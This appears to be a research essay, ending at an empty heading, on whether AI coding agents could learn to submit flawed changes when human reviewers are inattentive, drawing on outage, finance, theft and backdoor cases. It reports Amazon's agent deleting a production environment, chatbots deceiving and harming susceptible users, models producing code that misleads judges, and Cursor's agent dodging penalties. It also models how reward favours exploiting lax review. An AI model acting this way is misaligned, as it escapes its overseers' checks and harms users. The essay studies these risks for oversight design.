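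Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the outages to pressure to patch many flaws at once. Surfing Complexity mentions press reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA were giving Congress a similar explanation.

The organisations themselves mostly gave other causes. The table draws on Surfing Complexity, CBS News, Mother Jones and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026).

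| Organisation | Cause given in public | Publicly tied to urgent patching |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Systems did not restart properly after PHP patches | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect, exposed by unusual load | No |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Network equipment flooded with data | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware systems | No |
| Apple | An internal update | No |
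| Workday | Backup systems wrote to live databases | No |

For the other three organisations (Anthropic, United and Marriott), the blog's author found no details of what had failed. Apple's internal update could have been a security patch, so the "no" entries don't rule out a link. Still, only one case supporting a common cause is confirmed, and the rest is suspicion.

On television, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, linked the NSA outage to PHP patching, which he said had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". The NSA described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since an organisation can install an urgent patch during planned maintenance. The outage came almost four weeks after the October warning, which would have left time for testing. Nobody has publicly said what testing the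 NSA did or who approved the patch.

Warner argued that installing many patches at once had put too much strain on old systems. This explanation also doesn't require careless approval, because a reviewer can check one patch thoroughly without knowing what else is due to change that night.

Microsoft's outage, which lasted almost 24 hours, is closer to a counterexample, because the defect came from a fix that had passed through an unhurried approval process. The company began installing the fix in July. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, who explained that the fix went through the normal gradual rollout over several weeks and then ran everywhere for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used weaker machines and different traffic. On 12 November, reduced server capacity, extra traffic from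 Teams and the North American peak exposed it. At the worst point, it put more than 80% of the affected servers out of action.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that the company's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a defect from months before, so engineers wrote an update during the outage. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back. In this case, the rushed change ended the outage.

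### A workaround before a deadline

eMudhra, an Indian security company, is a better example of deadline pressure than of an emergency. It ran certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites by signing digital certificates. An authority signs with a private key, a secret number, and anyone who learns that number can forge certificates for other people's websites.

In October 2026, a researcher reported that eight of eMudhra's authorities had private keys that were very easy to guess. ABP Live's *eMudhra Apologises For Weak Crypto Keys, Announces Independent Security Review* lists the keys as 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. A proper key of this type is one of about 4 × 10^115 possible numbers.

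The trouble began on 30 April 2025. eMudhra wanted some of its new authorities to operate in Europe and the United States because customers needed their data to stay there. It had ordered secure key-storage devices for the American site that month, but delivery was late. Chrome was also about to limit new authorities to vouching for websites, and eMudhra apparently wanted its authorities to vouch for users too. eMudhra's incident report mentions 15 June 2025, and Surfing Complexity infers that the company was trying to register the authorities before then.

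So the engineers created the keys in India and planned to move them abroad later. The devices came from different manufacturers, and the engineers had to write their own program to transfer keys between them. They rehearsed the transfer during the key-creation ceremony. A bug in the program cut each key to a single byte, which can hold only 256 different values. For each authority, eMudhra then had a strong key and a weak key with the same label, and staff used the weak ones by mistake.

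An eMudhra employee described the rehearsal as "an approved deviation" from the usual procedure, but the public accounts don't show who approved it or what that person checked. More than six weeks remained until 15 June, which was plenty of time to compare the new certificates with the original keys. The deadline seems to have caused harm more by pushing the engineers into an unfamiliar procedure than by leaving them too little time to check it.

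eMudhra may also have had the wrong deadline. *Surfing Complexity* points out that Chrome already trusted eMudhra's main authority, and that the deadline for companies in that position was June 2026. Chrome later postponed it to March 2027, according to another company's report in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Bug 2055551*. If this is right, eMudhra took the shortcut more than a year before its actual deadline.

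An early warning came on 5 June 2025, when a monitoring service found that six of eMudhra's lists of cancelled certificates had invalid signatures, as the company acknowledged in Mozilla Bugzilla's *Bug 1970728* (2025). NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* quotes Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, as saying that eMudhra responded by signing the lists again with the weak keys. That would have removed the error but not its cause, much as the Linux developers fixed only the surface symptoms of a crash.

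The keys stayed in place for another 16 months. Business Today's *eMudhra shares plunge 14%, take three day fall to 34%; here's why* reports that the authorities passed independent audits two years in a row. Those auditors had no June deadline, so hurry can explain how the flaw arose but not why it lasted so long.

### An AI agent that needed no second approval

In December 2025, an AI agent contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Amazon would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers had not needed it.

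Amazon blamed the incident on access rights that someone had set up wrongly, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the incident affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Neither account mentions an outage or a deadline before the agent acted. The incident shows the danger of having no approval gate, but it is not evidence about whether such gates weaken under time pressure.

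### Emergency changes that leave no report

Cloudflare says it had used its killswitch "on a number of occasions" before December 2025 to contain incidents. The company published a detailed account of the failure, but estimating the killswitch's risk also requires the number of times it worked. One failure after four successful uses would mean a failure rate of 20%, while one after 99 would mean 1%.

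Incident reports can make emergency changes look worse than they are, because a successful fix usually leaves no major incident to write about. Surfing Complexity conjectures that most major incidents in very reliable systems involve either an attempt to fix a minor problem or a safety mechanism that behaves unexpectedly. The killswitch outage fits both descriptions. The conjecture could be true of published incidents even if attempts to fix minor problems prevented a hundred outages for each one they caused.

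Companies could get better evidence from the full review that many already require after an emergency. Suppose that over a year, reviewers at one company send back 12 flawed emergency changes before installation, and the later reviews find flaws in another 8 that those reviewers had approved. The catch rate for emergency changes is then at most 12 out of 20, or 60%, because the later reviews will have missed some flaws too.

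The company could give a random 5% of its ordinary changes the same late review. If this finds three missed flaws, there are probably about 60 among all the ordinary changes. If reviewers had sent back 140 flawed ones, the ordinary catch rate is at most about 70%. With only 20 flawed emergency changes, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap between the two catch rates. A single company might therefore need several years of records, or need to combine its records with those of other companies. The later reviewers would also need to be unaware of which changes had caused trouble, since a flaw is much easier to find when you know it is there.

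## People who time submissions for inattentive moments

A proposer can exploit a pressured period only if they can spot it and wait for it. Drug companies seem not to have done this, perhaps because an application takes so long. Company managers, politicians and thieves can act much faster, and there is some evidence that they time their actions for when others are paying less attention.

Evidence that people time submissions for inattentive moments has to show both that attention falls at certain times and that someone chooses those times hoping for less scrutiny. Either can be true without the other. A developer who always finishes work on Friday evening may get careless reviews without planning to, and a manager may save bad news for a Friday when people are reading as closely as ever. Researchers test for inattention by comparing responses to similar items at different times. They test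 for deliberate timing by checking whether worse items appear at quiet times, and whether the people responsible knew how bad the items were before they picked the time.

### Earnings news on Fridays

U.S. public companies announce their earnings every quarter and can largely choose the day and hour. In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2008) studied 143,583 announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, including 8,166 made on Fridays. They measured each earnings surprise as the company's earnings per share minus the median analyst forecast, divided by the share price.

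If the coming weekend distracts investors, an earnings surprise announced on Friday should move the share price less at first and more later, as people catch up. DellaVigna and Pollet compared the returns of companies that had very good surprises with those of companies that had very bad ones. The gap over the first two days was about 15% smaller for Friday announcements than for announcements on other weekdays, and the further gap that built up over the next 15 weeks or so was about 70% larger. Trading volume was also 8% lower around Friday announcements.

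Their model explains why a manager might take advantage of this. A manager who cares about this week's share price should release sufficiently bad news when investors are distracted, because the price will fall less. One who cares only about the long-run price has no reason to, since it ends up the same either way. In an earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet reported that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise. However, the weaker first reaction was mostly to good news, where inattention hurts the company, so managers with bad news to hide gained less from Fridays than the 15% suggests.

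Companies that announce on Fridays might also differ from those that don't. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argued that this selection effect explains the whole pattern. They found weaker reactions on Fridays to announcements of earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. According to Vedrashko's summary (2016), they then compared Monday-to-Thursday reactions for companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with those for companies that had made none. The first group got weaker reactions on those days too, and its reactions on Fridays were no different from its reactions on other days.

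Suppose that big news moves share prices by 6% at half of all companies and by 4% at the other half, whatever the day. Only companies in the 4% group ever announce on Fridays. If announcements from Monday to Thursday come equally from both groups, the average move is 5% on those days and 4% on Fridays. The reaction looks 20% weaker on Fridays, even though investors are paying just as much attention.

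The dispute isn't completely settled. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, found no Friday inattention in Australia. But they describe the American effect as remaining after the correction only for earnings announcements, the kind DellaVigna and Pollet studied.

### Bad news after the market closes

Share prices are an indirect measure of attention, since many things affect how far they move. In *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015) looked instead at what people did when the news came out. They used 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011 and compared each company with itself at different times, which controls for permanent differences between companies.

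| Measure of attention | After trading hours, compared with earlier in the day | Busiest days for announcements, compared with the slowest |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about the earnings | 7% lower | 12% lower |
| Speed at which analysts updated forecasts | 7% lower | 4% lower |
| Downloads of official company filings | 19% lower | 30% lower |
| Google searches for the company's share symbol | No change | 2% lower |

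Attention was no lower on Fridays, and downloads were higher.

Managers nonetheless released worse news at all three times. The average company missed its forecast by 0.1% of its share price, or 5 cents on a $50 share. For a share at that price, results were about 3.5 cents worse after hours and 9.5 cents worse on Fridays than in other announcements, and about 5 cents worse on the busiest days than on the slowest. deHaan and colleagues report these differences as 70%, 190% and 100% of the average miss, percentages that are large because the average miss is so small.

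The managers probably knew their results when they chose the time to announce them. Most companies finish closing their accounts within ten days of the end of the quarter, and the typical company sets its announcement date a few days after that. Companies also gave less notice of bad news. When they moved their announcements from a quiet time to a more prominent one, their news tended to be better than before. Together these patterns are good evidence of deliberate timing, though deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a manager's intent. A bad quarter might take longer to discuss, delaying the announcement until the evening.

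A manager who times an announcement is also hard to catch, because companies often change their schedules. In any one year, 82% of them announced on a different weekday at least once, usually for routine reasons such as an executive's diary. Switching to a quieter time did not attract extra attention. Timed pull requests are hard to spot for the same reason, since developers submit them at all hours and one at six on a Friday looks normal.

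The worst news came out on Fridays, even though attention was no lower then. deHaan and colleagues think managers may mistakenly expect less attention on Fridays. The habit may even have backfired. When a company scheduled an announcement for a Friday, its shares fell by about 0.28% relative to the market, apparently because investors guessed that the news would be bad. Code reviewers who noticed that a proposer's risky changes always came on Fridays could similarly protect themselves by reading that proposer's Friday changes more carefully.

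Friday evenings may be different from the rest of Friday. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found that companies announced their worst earnings on Friday evenings, and did so later in the evening than on other days. These companies were also less likely to hold a conference call, where investors could ask questions. Insiders then traded in the direction of the news, which suggests that they expected the price to keep moving. The researchers rejected the general Friday effect, but they believe that some managers hide news on Friday evenings, and they regard only those announcements as rational opportunism.

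Professional investors may be harder to distract than the public. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of health regulators' warnings about new side effects of drugs. People shared Friday warnings 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. Regulators may publish urgent warnings as soon as they can and leave minor ones until Friday, which could explain some of that gap.

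### Military operations and executive orders

Politicians can know years ahead when the public will be distracted by some events, because elections and big sports events have fixed dates. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested whether the Israeli military timed operations against Palestinians for days when American television would be covering other news. They combined daily records of attacks by both sides from 2000 to 2011 with data on how long the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC spent on the top three stories unrelated to the conflict. They also listed scheduled American political and sports events that dominated the news.

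Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days just before these American events and 38.7% of other days. The days before the events also had 1.51 times as many victims on average. These are simple averages, so part of the gap could arise if more of the events happened to fall in periods of heavy fighting.

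The differences between types of operation are harder to explain away. The link with American news held for attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and bring bad publicity, but not for those with light weapons. It was also absent for targeted killings, which the military considers too urgent to postpone. Natural disasters also fill the news, but nobody can plan attacks around them, and Israeli attacks were no more common when one dominated the news. Palestinian attacks showed no link with American news. Some other cause of increased violence would be unlikely to produce all of these differences.

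The attacks were linked to the next day's news, not the same day's. Durante and Zhuravskaya found that next-day reports contained more interviews with victims' relatives and more pictures of funerals than same-day reports. If this explanation is right, the planners were avoiding a particular kind of coverage and knew when it would appear. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, soon to be the military's chief of staff, said that it scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph.

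American presidents may do something similar with executive orders, which are instructions to the government that need no vote in Congress. Djourelova and Durante (2022), in *Media attention and strategic timing in politics*, examined orders from four decades and found that presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other important stories dominated the news. The pattern appeared only under divided government, when Congress is more likely to criticise the president, and mainly for orders likely to attract bad publicity. Deliberate timing would produce this pattern, because a president with a friendly Congress has less reason to avoid news coverage.

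In both cases, people seem to have timed only actions that they could delay and that an attentive public might object to. A software proposer who behaved the same way would hold optional, questionable changes until Friday evening and submit urgent fixes immediately. Comparing when the two kinds of change are submitted would therefore be a good test for deliberate timing. But the generals and presidents were trying to avoid criticism afterwards and didn't need the television audience's approval, so these studies show that people plan around inattention but don't show that a reviewer's inattention gets bad proposals approved.

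### Ransomware outside working hours

Criminals use ransomware to lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. The security company Sophos (2026) found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026), the report covers 661 incidents in 70 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Not all of these involved ransomware, so the 88% applies to fewer than 661 cases.

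A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside business hours, and a 50-hour week leaves 70%, so attackers who ignored the clock would still launch about three quarters of their ransomware outside business hours. The figure of 88% means that an hour at night or at the weekend had roughly two to three times as many launches as a working hour, which is a clear difference but much smaller than the split of 88% to 12% suggests.

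Time zones could explain some of it. Nine in the morning in Moscow is one or two in the morning in New York, so a gang in Moscow could keep office hours and still strike American companies while their staff were asleep. Researchers could check this by comparing the same gang's victims in different time zones.

The attackers also had no reviewer to get past. Nights and weekends help them because fewer people are around to notice and stop the attack. GitLab's holiday freezes are partly a response to the same problem.

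### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves used a bank official's login to send payment orders from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept an account. The Daily Star reports that they sent 35 orders for about $951 million between 8:36 p.m. on Thursday 4 February and 3:59 a.m. the next day. The New York Fed stopped 30 of them and paid out $101 million on the other five.

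| | Thu 4 | Fri 5 | Sat 6 | Sun 7 | Mon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Open | Open |
| New York Fed | Open | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Open |
| Philippine banks | Open | Open | Closed | Closed | Chinese New Year |

After Thursday, the next day when all three were open was Tuesday 9 February.

The thieves seem to have planned for this. Dhaka Tribune's *Anatomy of a bank robbery* (2016) reports that the accounts in the Philippines that received the money had been open since May 2015 and went unused until the day of the theft. According to the newspaper, the thieves were waiting for a long weekend. They may also have needed those months to get into the bank's systems, so the wait alone proves little. The Bangladeshi and American weekends are mismatched every week, but the Philippine holiday was rarer, so it is stronger evidence that someone chose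 the date deliberately.

If the reported times are Dhaka's, the orders reached the New York Fed during working hours, between 9:36 a.m. and 4:59 p.m. on a Thursday. The weakness was at Bangladesh Bank, whose staff could have told the Fed that the orders were false. Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says* reports that the Fed sent two messages that Thursday querying doubtful payments. Bangladesh Bank had few staff at the weekend and a printer fault, and it did not discover the fraud for two days.

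The delay was expensive. Eastern Eye's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that $22.7 million of the $81 million sent to the Philippines left one account on Friday afternoon. The remaining $58 million or so was still in the bank over the weekend while officials in Dhaka tried to cancel the payments. Most of the $81 million later disappeared. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a bank noticed that the recipient's name was misspelled and returned the money. The theft worked partly because the people with a reason to object found out too late, as with the votes that attackers have rushed through some blockchain organisations.

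An approval gate for software can have the same weakness. A reviewer who is alert at three on a Friday afternoon may still approve a harmful change because the one colleague who would recognise the problem has gone home. Checking the reviewer's local time would not reveal this.

### XZ Utils before a Linux release

XZ Utils is a free file-compression tool that comes with many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent contributor, became one of the project's maintainers, and then hid a backdoor (a secret way into a computer) in the software.

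The harmful code entered the xz project on 26 February 2024, according to Canonical's *Noble Numbat Beta delayed (xz/liblzma security update)* (2024). Canonical makes Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and had planned to publish a test version of its next release on 4 April. Like the Linux kernel and Chrome, Ubuntu accepts mostly bug fixes in the weeks before a release, and a component that misses the cut-off usually waits six months for the next release.

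Launchpad's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)* is a request that Ubuntu adopt one of the compromised versions. The requester claimed to be an XZ maintainer, described the version as containing only bug fixes, and pointed out that it would remove an annoying warning from a testing tool. Ubuntu's developers had a plausible reason to accept it and little time left before the release.

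The attempt failed because Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor. He issued a public warning on 29 March (Dubex, 2024), which was Good Friday, so many of the people who had to respond were on holiday. Canonical rebuilt every package it had made for the release since the harmful code appeared, and postponed the test version by a week.

This case is good evidence that the attacker was patient, but weaker evidence that they chose a moment when reviewers would be inattentive. The release schedule alone could explain the hurry, since an honest maintainer who had just fixed a bug would also want the fix in the next Ubuntu release and would send much the same request at the same time of year. The attacker got so far mainly because of the trust they had built up over two years, which would have made reviewers less suspicious on any day.

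### Calendar, motive and planning

All of these people knew the calendar. The managers could look up the busiest weeks for earnings news, which hardly change from year to year, and the Bangladesh Bank thieves apparently knew the holidays of three countries. An AI coding agent may not know where its reviewer lives or who is on duty, but it could find out from staff calendars or a log of past approvals, which many companies might let it read for ordinary reasons.

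They also had a motive before the opportunity arose. A manager wants to protect the share price or her own reputation, and a thief wants the money. An AI proposer would need an equivalent motive, which could come, for example, from training that rewarded it for getting changes approved regardless of their quality.

Finally, they could plan ahead. Managers chose a date about two weeks in advance, and the thieves had their accounts ready for nearly nine months. A coding agent typically starts when someone gives it a task and opens a pull request when it finishes, so the hour of submission depends on the person who assigned the work. An agent that works through a list of changes over several days has more freedom, because it can decide which to submit on Tuesday morning and which on Friday night.

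The managers' mistake about Fridays suggests that a proposer can start targeting a period without having found that scrutiny is weaker then. The managers seem to have acted on a common belief that nobody reads the news before the weekend, and they continued even though the data show no drop in attention. An AI system trained on human writing will have been trained on many examples of advice based on that belief.

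## Whether an AI proposer could learn to choose its moment

An AI system could learn from human writing the belief that reviewers are lax on Fridays. It would be harder for the system to discover from its own experience when reviewers are careless. Whether it could depends on what it can observe, how developers train it, and how much reviewers' care actually varies.

### Four conditions for learning from experience

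The system needs some sign that a pressured period has begun. Language models are bad at telling the time on their own. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that they lack a consistent notion of even the year, because what they learn from text early in training is hard to correct later. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with an awareness of passing time, but leaves open how models acquire it. But a coding agent can usually check the clock on the computer it works on, and it learns of an outage when someone asks it to fix one.

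Reviewers can also become less careful for reasons unrelated to the time of day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers, one who has to approve every small action an agent takes and one who gets only five requests. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the first reviewer is clicking "Approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through, while the second still reads each request carefully.

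Approval also has to affect what the system does next, or the system can't learn from it. This can happen through training, which adjusts the model itself, or through memory, such as a log of past reviews that the agent reads before its next task.

For an AI proposer to learn to choose its moment, the catch rate must differ between periods. Nobody has measured this for professional code reviewers, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners oversee agents more or less closely depending on time pressure, among other things. In its survey, 40.2% of respondents reported letting agents run with little active monitoring, while 70.1% reported paying more attention when the work was important or risky. That extra attention would protect against the most dangerous changes, provided the reviewer recognises them as dangerous.

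Finally, submission times have to vary. An agent that only submits on Tuesday afternoons gets no information about Friday nights. It doesn't have to control the times, though, because developers who assign work at all hours create the variation.

### Reward, selection and planning

Reward could teach a model to submit flawed changes when review is lax, without the model intending to exploit reviewers. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's actions and adjust the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Suppose an approved change scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0. If flawed changes pass more often on Friday evenings, each round of training makes the model slightly more likely to submit flawed changes then, even if it has no concept of a tired reviewer.

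People could also produce the pattern by choosing between agents, even if neither agent learns anything. Suppose a company tries two agents that each submit 100 changes, 20 of them flawed. One submits in the afternoon, and the other submits in the evening because its tests take longer to run. Reviewers approve every sound change, but they approve 30% of flawed changes in the afternoon and 50% in the evening. The afternoon agent gets 86 approvals and the evening agent gets 90, so the company keeps the evening agent, although it puts ten flawed changes into production instead of six.

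The mistake could then grow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This is reasonable if the data include flaws that people find later. If the data include only approvals, the evening agent's requirements would be relaxed because its changes had already been checked less carefully.

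A model that planned deliberately would reason that reviewers will be less careful at a certain time and hold a change back until then, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves apparently waited for a long weekend. It would need a motive and the freedom to wait, but no training on approvals. Planning is also the easiest of these routes to detect in principle, since many models write out their reasoning and developers can read it. A habit that came from reward or selection might show up only as a pattern in the submission times.

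### What a pressured period is worth

The expected reward for submitting a flawed change at time *t* is

*R*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) − *d*(*t*) × *c*

Here *a* is the chance that reviewers approve the change, *d* is the chance that someone finds the flaw after approval, and *c* is the penalty if the flaw is found. Approval is worth 1.

Suppose flawed changes pass 30% of the time in normal periods and 50% of the time in pressured ones. The table shows how many of 100 flawed changes would pass as an agent moves more of them into pressured periods.

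| Share submitted in pressured periods | Approved in normal periods | Approved in pressured periods | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 34 |
| 80% | 6 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 46 |

Twelve more flaws get through, although the agent's code is no better and the reviewers are no worse than before.

Whether the agent gains by choosing pressured periods depends on what happens to the flaws after approval. If people later find a quarter of the approved flaws, *d* is 0.075 in normal periods and 0.125 in pressured ones. With a penalty of 2, the expected reward is 0.15 in normal periods and 0.25 in pressured ones, so the agent still gains by choosing pressured periods.

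If people find 60% of the approved flaws, the expected reward for submitting a flawed change becomes −0.06 in normal periods and −0.10 in pressured ones. The loss is larger when reviewers are lax because they approve more flawed changes, which can then be found and penalized. With these numbers, the expected reward turns negative once people find more than half of the approved flaws, so a company could remove the incentive to exploit lax periods without making its reviewers equally alert at all hours.

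But the system can't learn from a penalty until someone finds the flaw, and bugs can last for more than a year, as the Linux records showed. If a company retrains its agent every week on the latest approvals, it will count most hidden flaws as successes long before anyone finds them. For training purposes, *d* is then close to zero, even if people eventually find many of the flaws.

An agent that can't choose when it works could still learn to be careless at certain times. Suppose developers also reward speed, and the extra work needed to avoid a flaw lowers the agent's reward by 0.6. A careful change then earns 0.4 (1 − 0.6) at any hour. A careless, flawed one earns 0.3 in a normal period and 0.5 in a pressured one, if nobody finds the flaw later. Training would therefore favour careful changes in normal periods and careless ones in pressured periods such as Friday night, even if a person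 decided when each task began.

### How much experience it would take

By a common rule of thumb, a statistician would need the results for about 96 flawed changes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 30% to 50%. A busy team of agents could produce that many in weeks. But if only one flawed change in 20 goes to review during a pressured period, the team would have to produce 1,920 to get 96 reviewed under pressure. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,400 flawed changes in each period.

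The system may be unable to identify which of its changes are flawed. If 20% are flawed and reviewers approve all the sound ones, its overall approval rate is 86% in normal periods and 90% in pressured ones. Detecting that difference would take more than 1,000 changes in each kind of period.

Training can change a model's behaviour before a difference is statistically significant, though. After 20 flawed changes in each period, the pressured period would have more approvals about seven times in eight, and the model would already be shifting towards it. Training on so few cases would also produce some false habits, such as a preference for Wednesdays after a run of lucky approvals.

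A company could find the hours when its reviews are lax before an agent did, because an auditor needs no more data than the agent does to detect the pattern. An auditor who plants known flaws also doesn't have to work out which changes were bad. But the company would have to record when each review took place and look for the pattern, whereas training would pick it up without anyone looking.

### A chatbot that singled out susceptible users

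The closest experimental evidence concerns differences between people rather than times of day. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users treated the chatbot as a therapist. A few susceptible users rewarded it for encouraging a harmful habit, such as drug use, while the rest rewarded appropriate advice.

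Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It could identify the susceptible users because their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. Any consistent difference between the two groups was enough for the chatbot to learn from, even one unrelated to gullibility.

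The time of day could be a difference of that kind. The hour after midnight on five nights a week makes up 3% of the week, so a weakness confined to that hour would be about as rare as the susceptible users. The chatbot did not choose its users, but it learned to change its behaviour to suit them. An agent that learned to be careless late at night on tasks that other people schedule would be doing the same thing.

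Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one that exploited 2% of its users. Similarly, an agent that is careless only at midnight could pass any test whose tasks all appear to take place during the day.

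The researchers also tried using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in one setting it made the problem harder to see. A ticket-booking chatbot had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

When a trained chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. An agent that had learned to exploit late nights might likewise give only a respectable excuse in its written reasoning, such as the need to finish before the weekend.

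This evidence is limited because the users were simulated and the training covered only very short conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. Learning to hold a flawed change from Tuesday until Friday would require training over a much longer stretch. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent could adapt to the hour it is given than that it could learn to wait for a better one.

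### Programs that pass a quick check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model to please human judges makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model on an automatic imitation of human ratings. A pilot study had shown that people checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so in the programming part of the study, the researchers imitated human ratings by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests available.

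The researchers then gave ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. In a separate task, 35 people had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long text. For that task, the researchers tried one reward based on ratings of similar answers and another based on general chatbot preferences.

| Wrong outputs that people accepted | Before training | After training |
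|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Answers, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of wrong programs that the students caught fell from about 70% to 52%, while the share of programs that were correct hardly changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the drop. These programs were harder to read, and the wrong ones often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

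The study's time limits applied only to the people who judged the results after training, so it does not show a model learning to exploit hurried judges. One of the rewards for the reading task came from people who had no time limit. Everyone who judged programs had the same ten minutes, so there was no period of laxer judging for the model to discover.

The experiment does show that rewarding a model for passing a shallow check can teach it to produce work that passes shallow checks. If reviewers check shallowly on Friday evenings and the model trains on their approvals, it could learn the same thing. The 18-point increase for programs is also close to the 20 points assumed above for a pressured period. So a model whose code became harder to check could do about as much damage at any hour as one that timed its proposals for pressured periods, and a model could do both.

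### Training on developers' approvals

Those experiments used simulated users and automatic rewards, but some companies now train coding models on the responses of working developers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the company trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject, and that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

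In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, its coding agent. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can produce a new version about every five hours. It then compares versions on real users and deploys the new one if the results are good. For one version, the training made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely.

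So approval, or something close to it, already influences the training of a widely used agent, through both reward and selection. The comparison on real users offers some protection, because if two versions work over the same hours, neither benefits from being tested at a lax time. But a version that behaves worse only at lax times, and saves effort by doing so, could still win the comparison.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, it learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, and to issue broken commands that earned no negative reward. It couldn't lose points for an edit it didn't make. This is the closest known case of a model in a commercial product learning when not to submit, but Composer seems to have been avoiding difficult tasks, and there is no sign that it was waiting for a less careful user.

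Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training of this kind could reinforce itself. An alert reviewer might examine an agent's plan and refuse it, while a tired one approves it because it reads smoothly. If the company counts every approval as a success, training favours whatever gets past the tired reviewer, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make reviewers less attentive, so the next round of approvals is an even worse guide to quality. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the company measures approval when it wants well-checked work.

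The worked example shows how this would distort the training data. When 20% of flawed changes go to review in pressured periods, those changes supply 10 of the 34 wrongful approvals, or 29%. Once the agent has raised that share to 80%, they supply 40 of 46, or 87%, so most of what the model learns about getting flawed code approved comes from reviewers under pressure.

Mitchell and colleagues write that an agent able to predict what a reviewer is unlikely to inspect could choose "plans, explanations, or timing" that keep bad behaviour from being noticed. But theirs is a position paper, which argues from earlier research and doesn't test the loop. The separate steps are plausible, since people do tire of approving things and models do learn to produce what their evaluators rate highly, but how strong the whole loop is in practice is unknown.

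### No known case of a chosen hour

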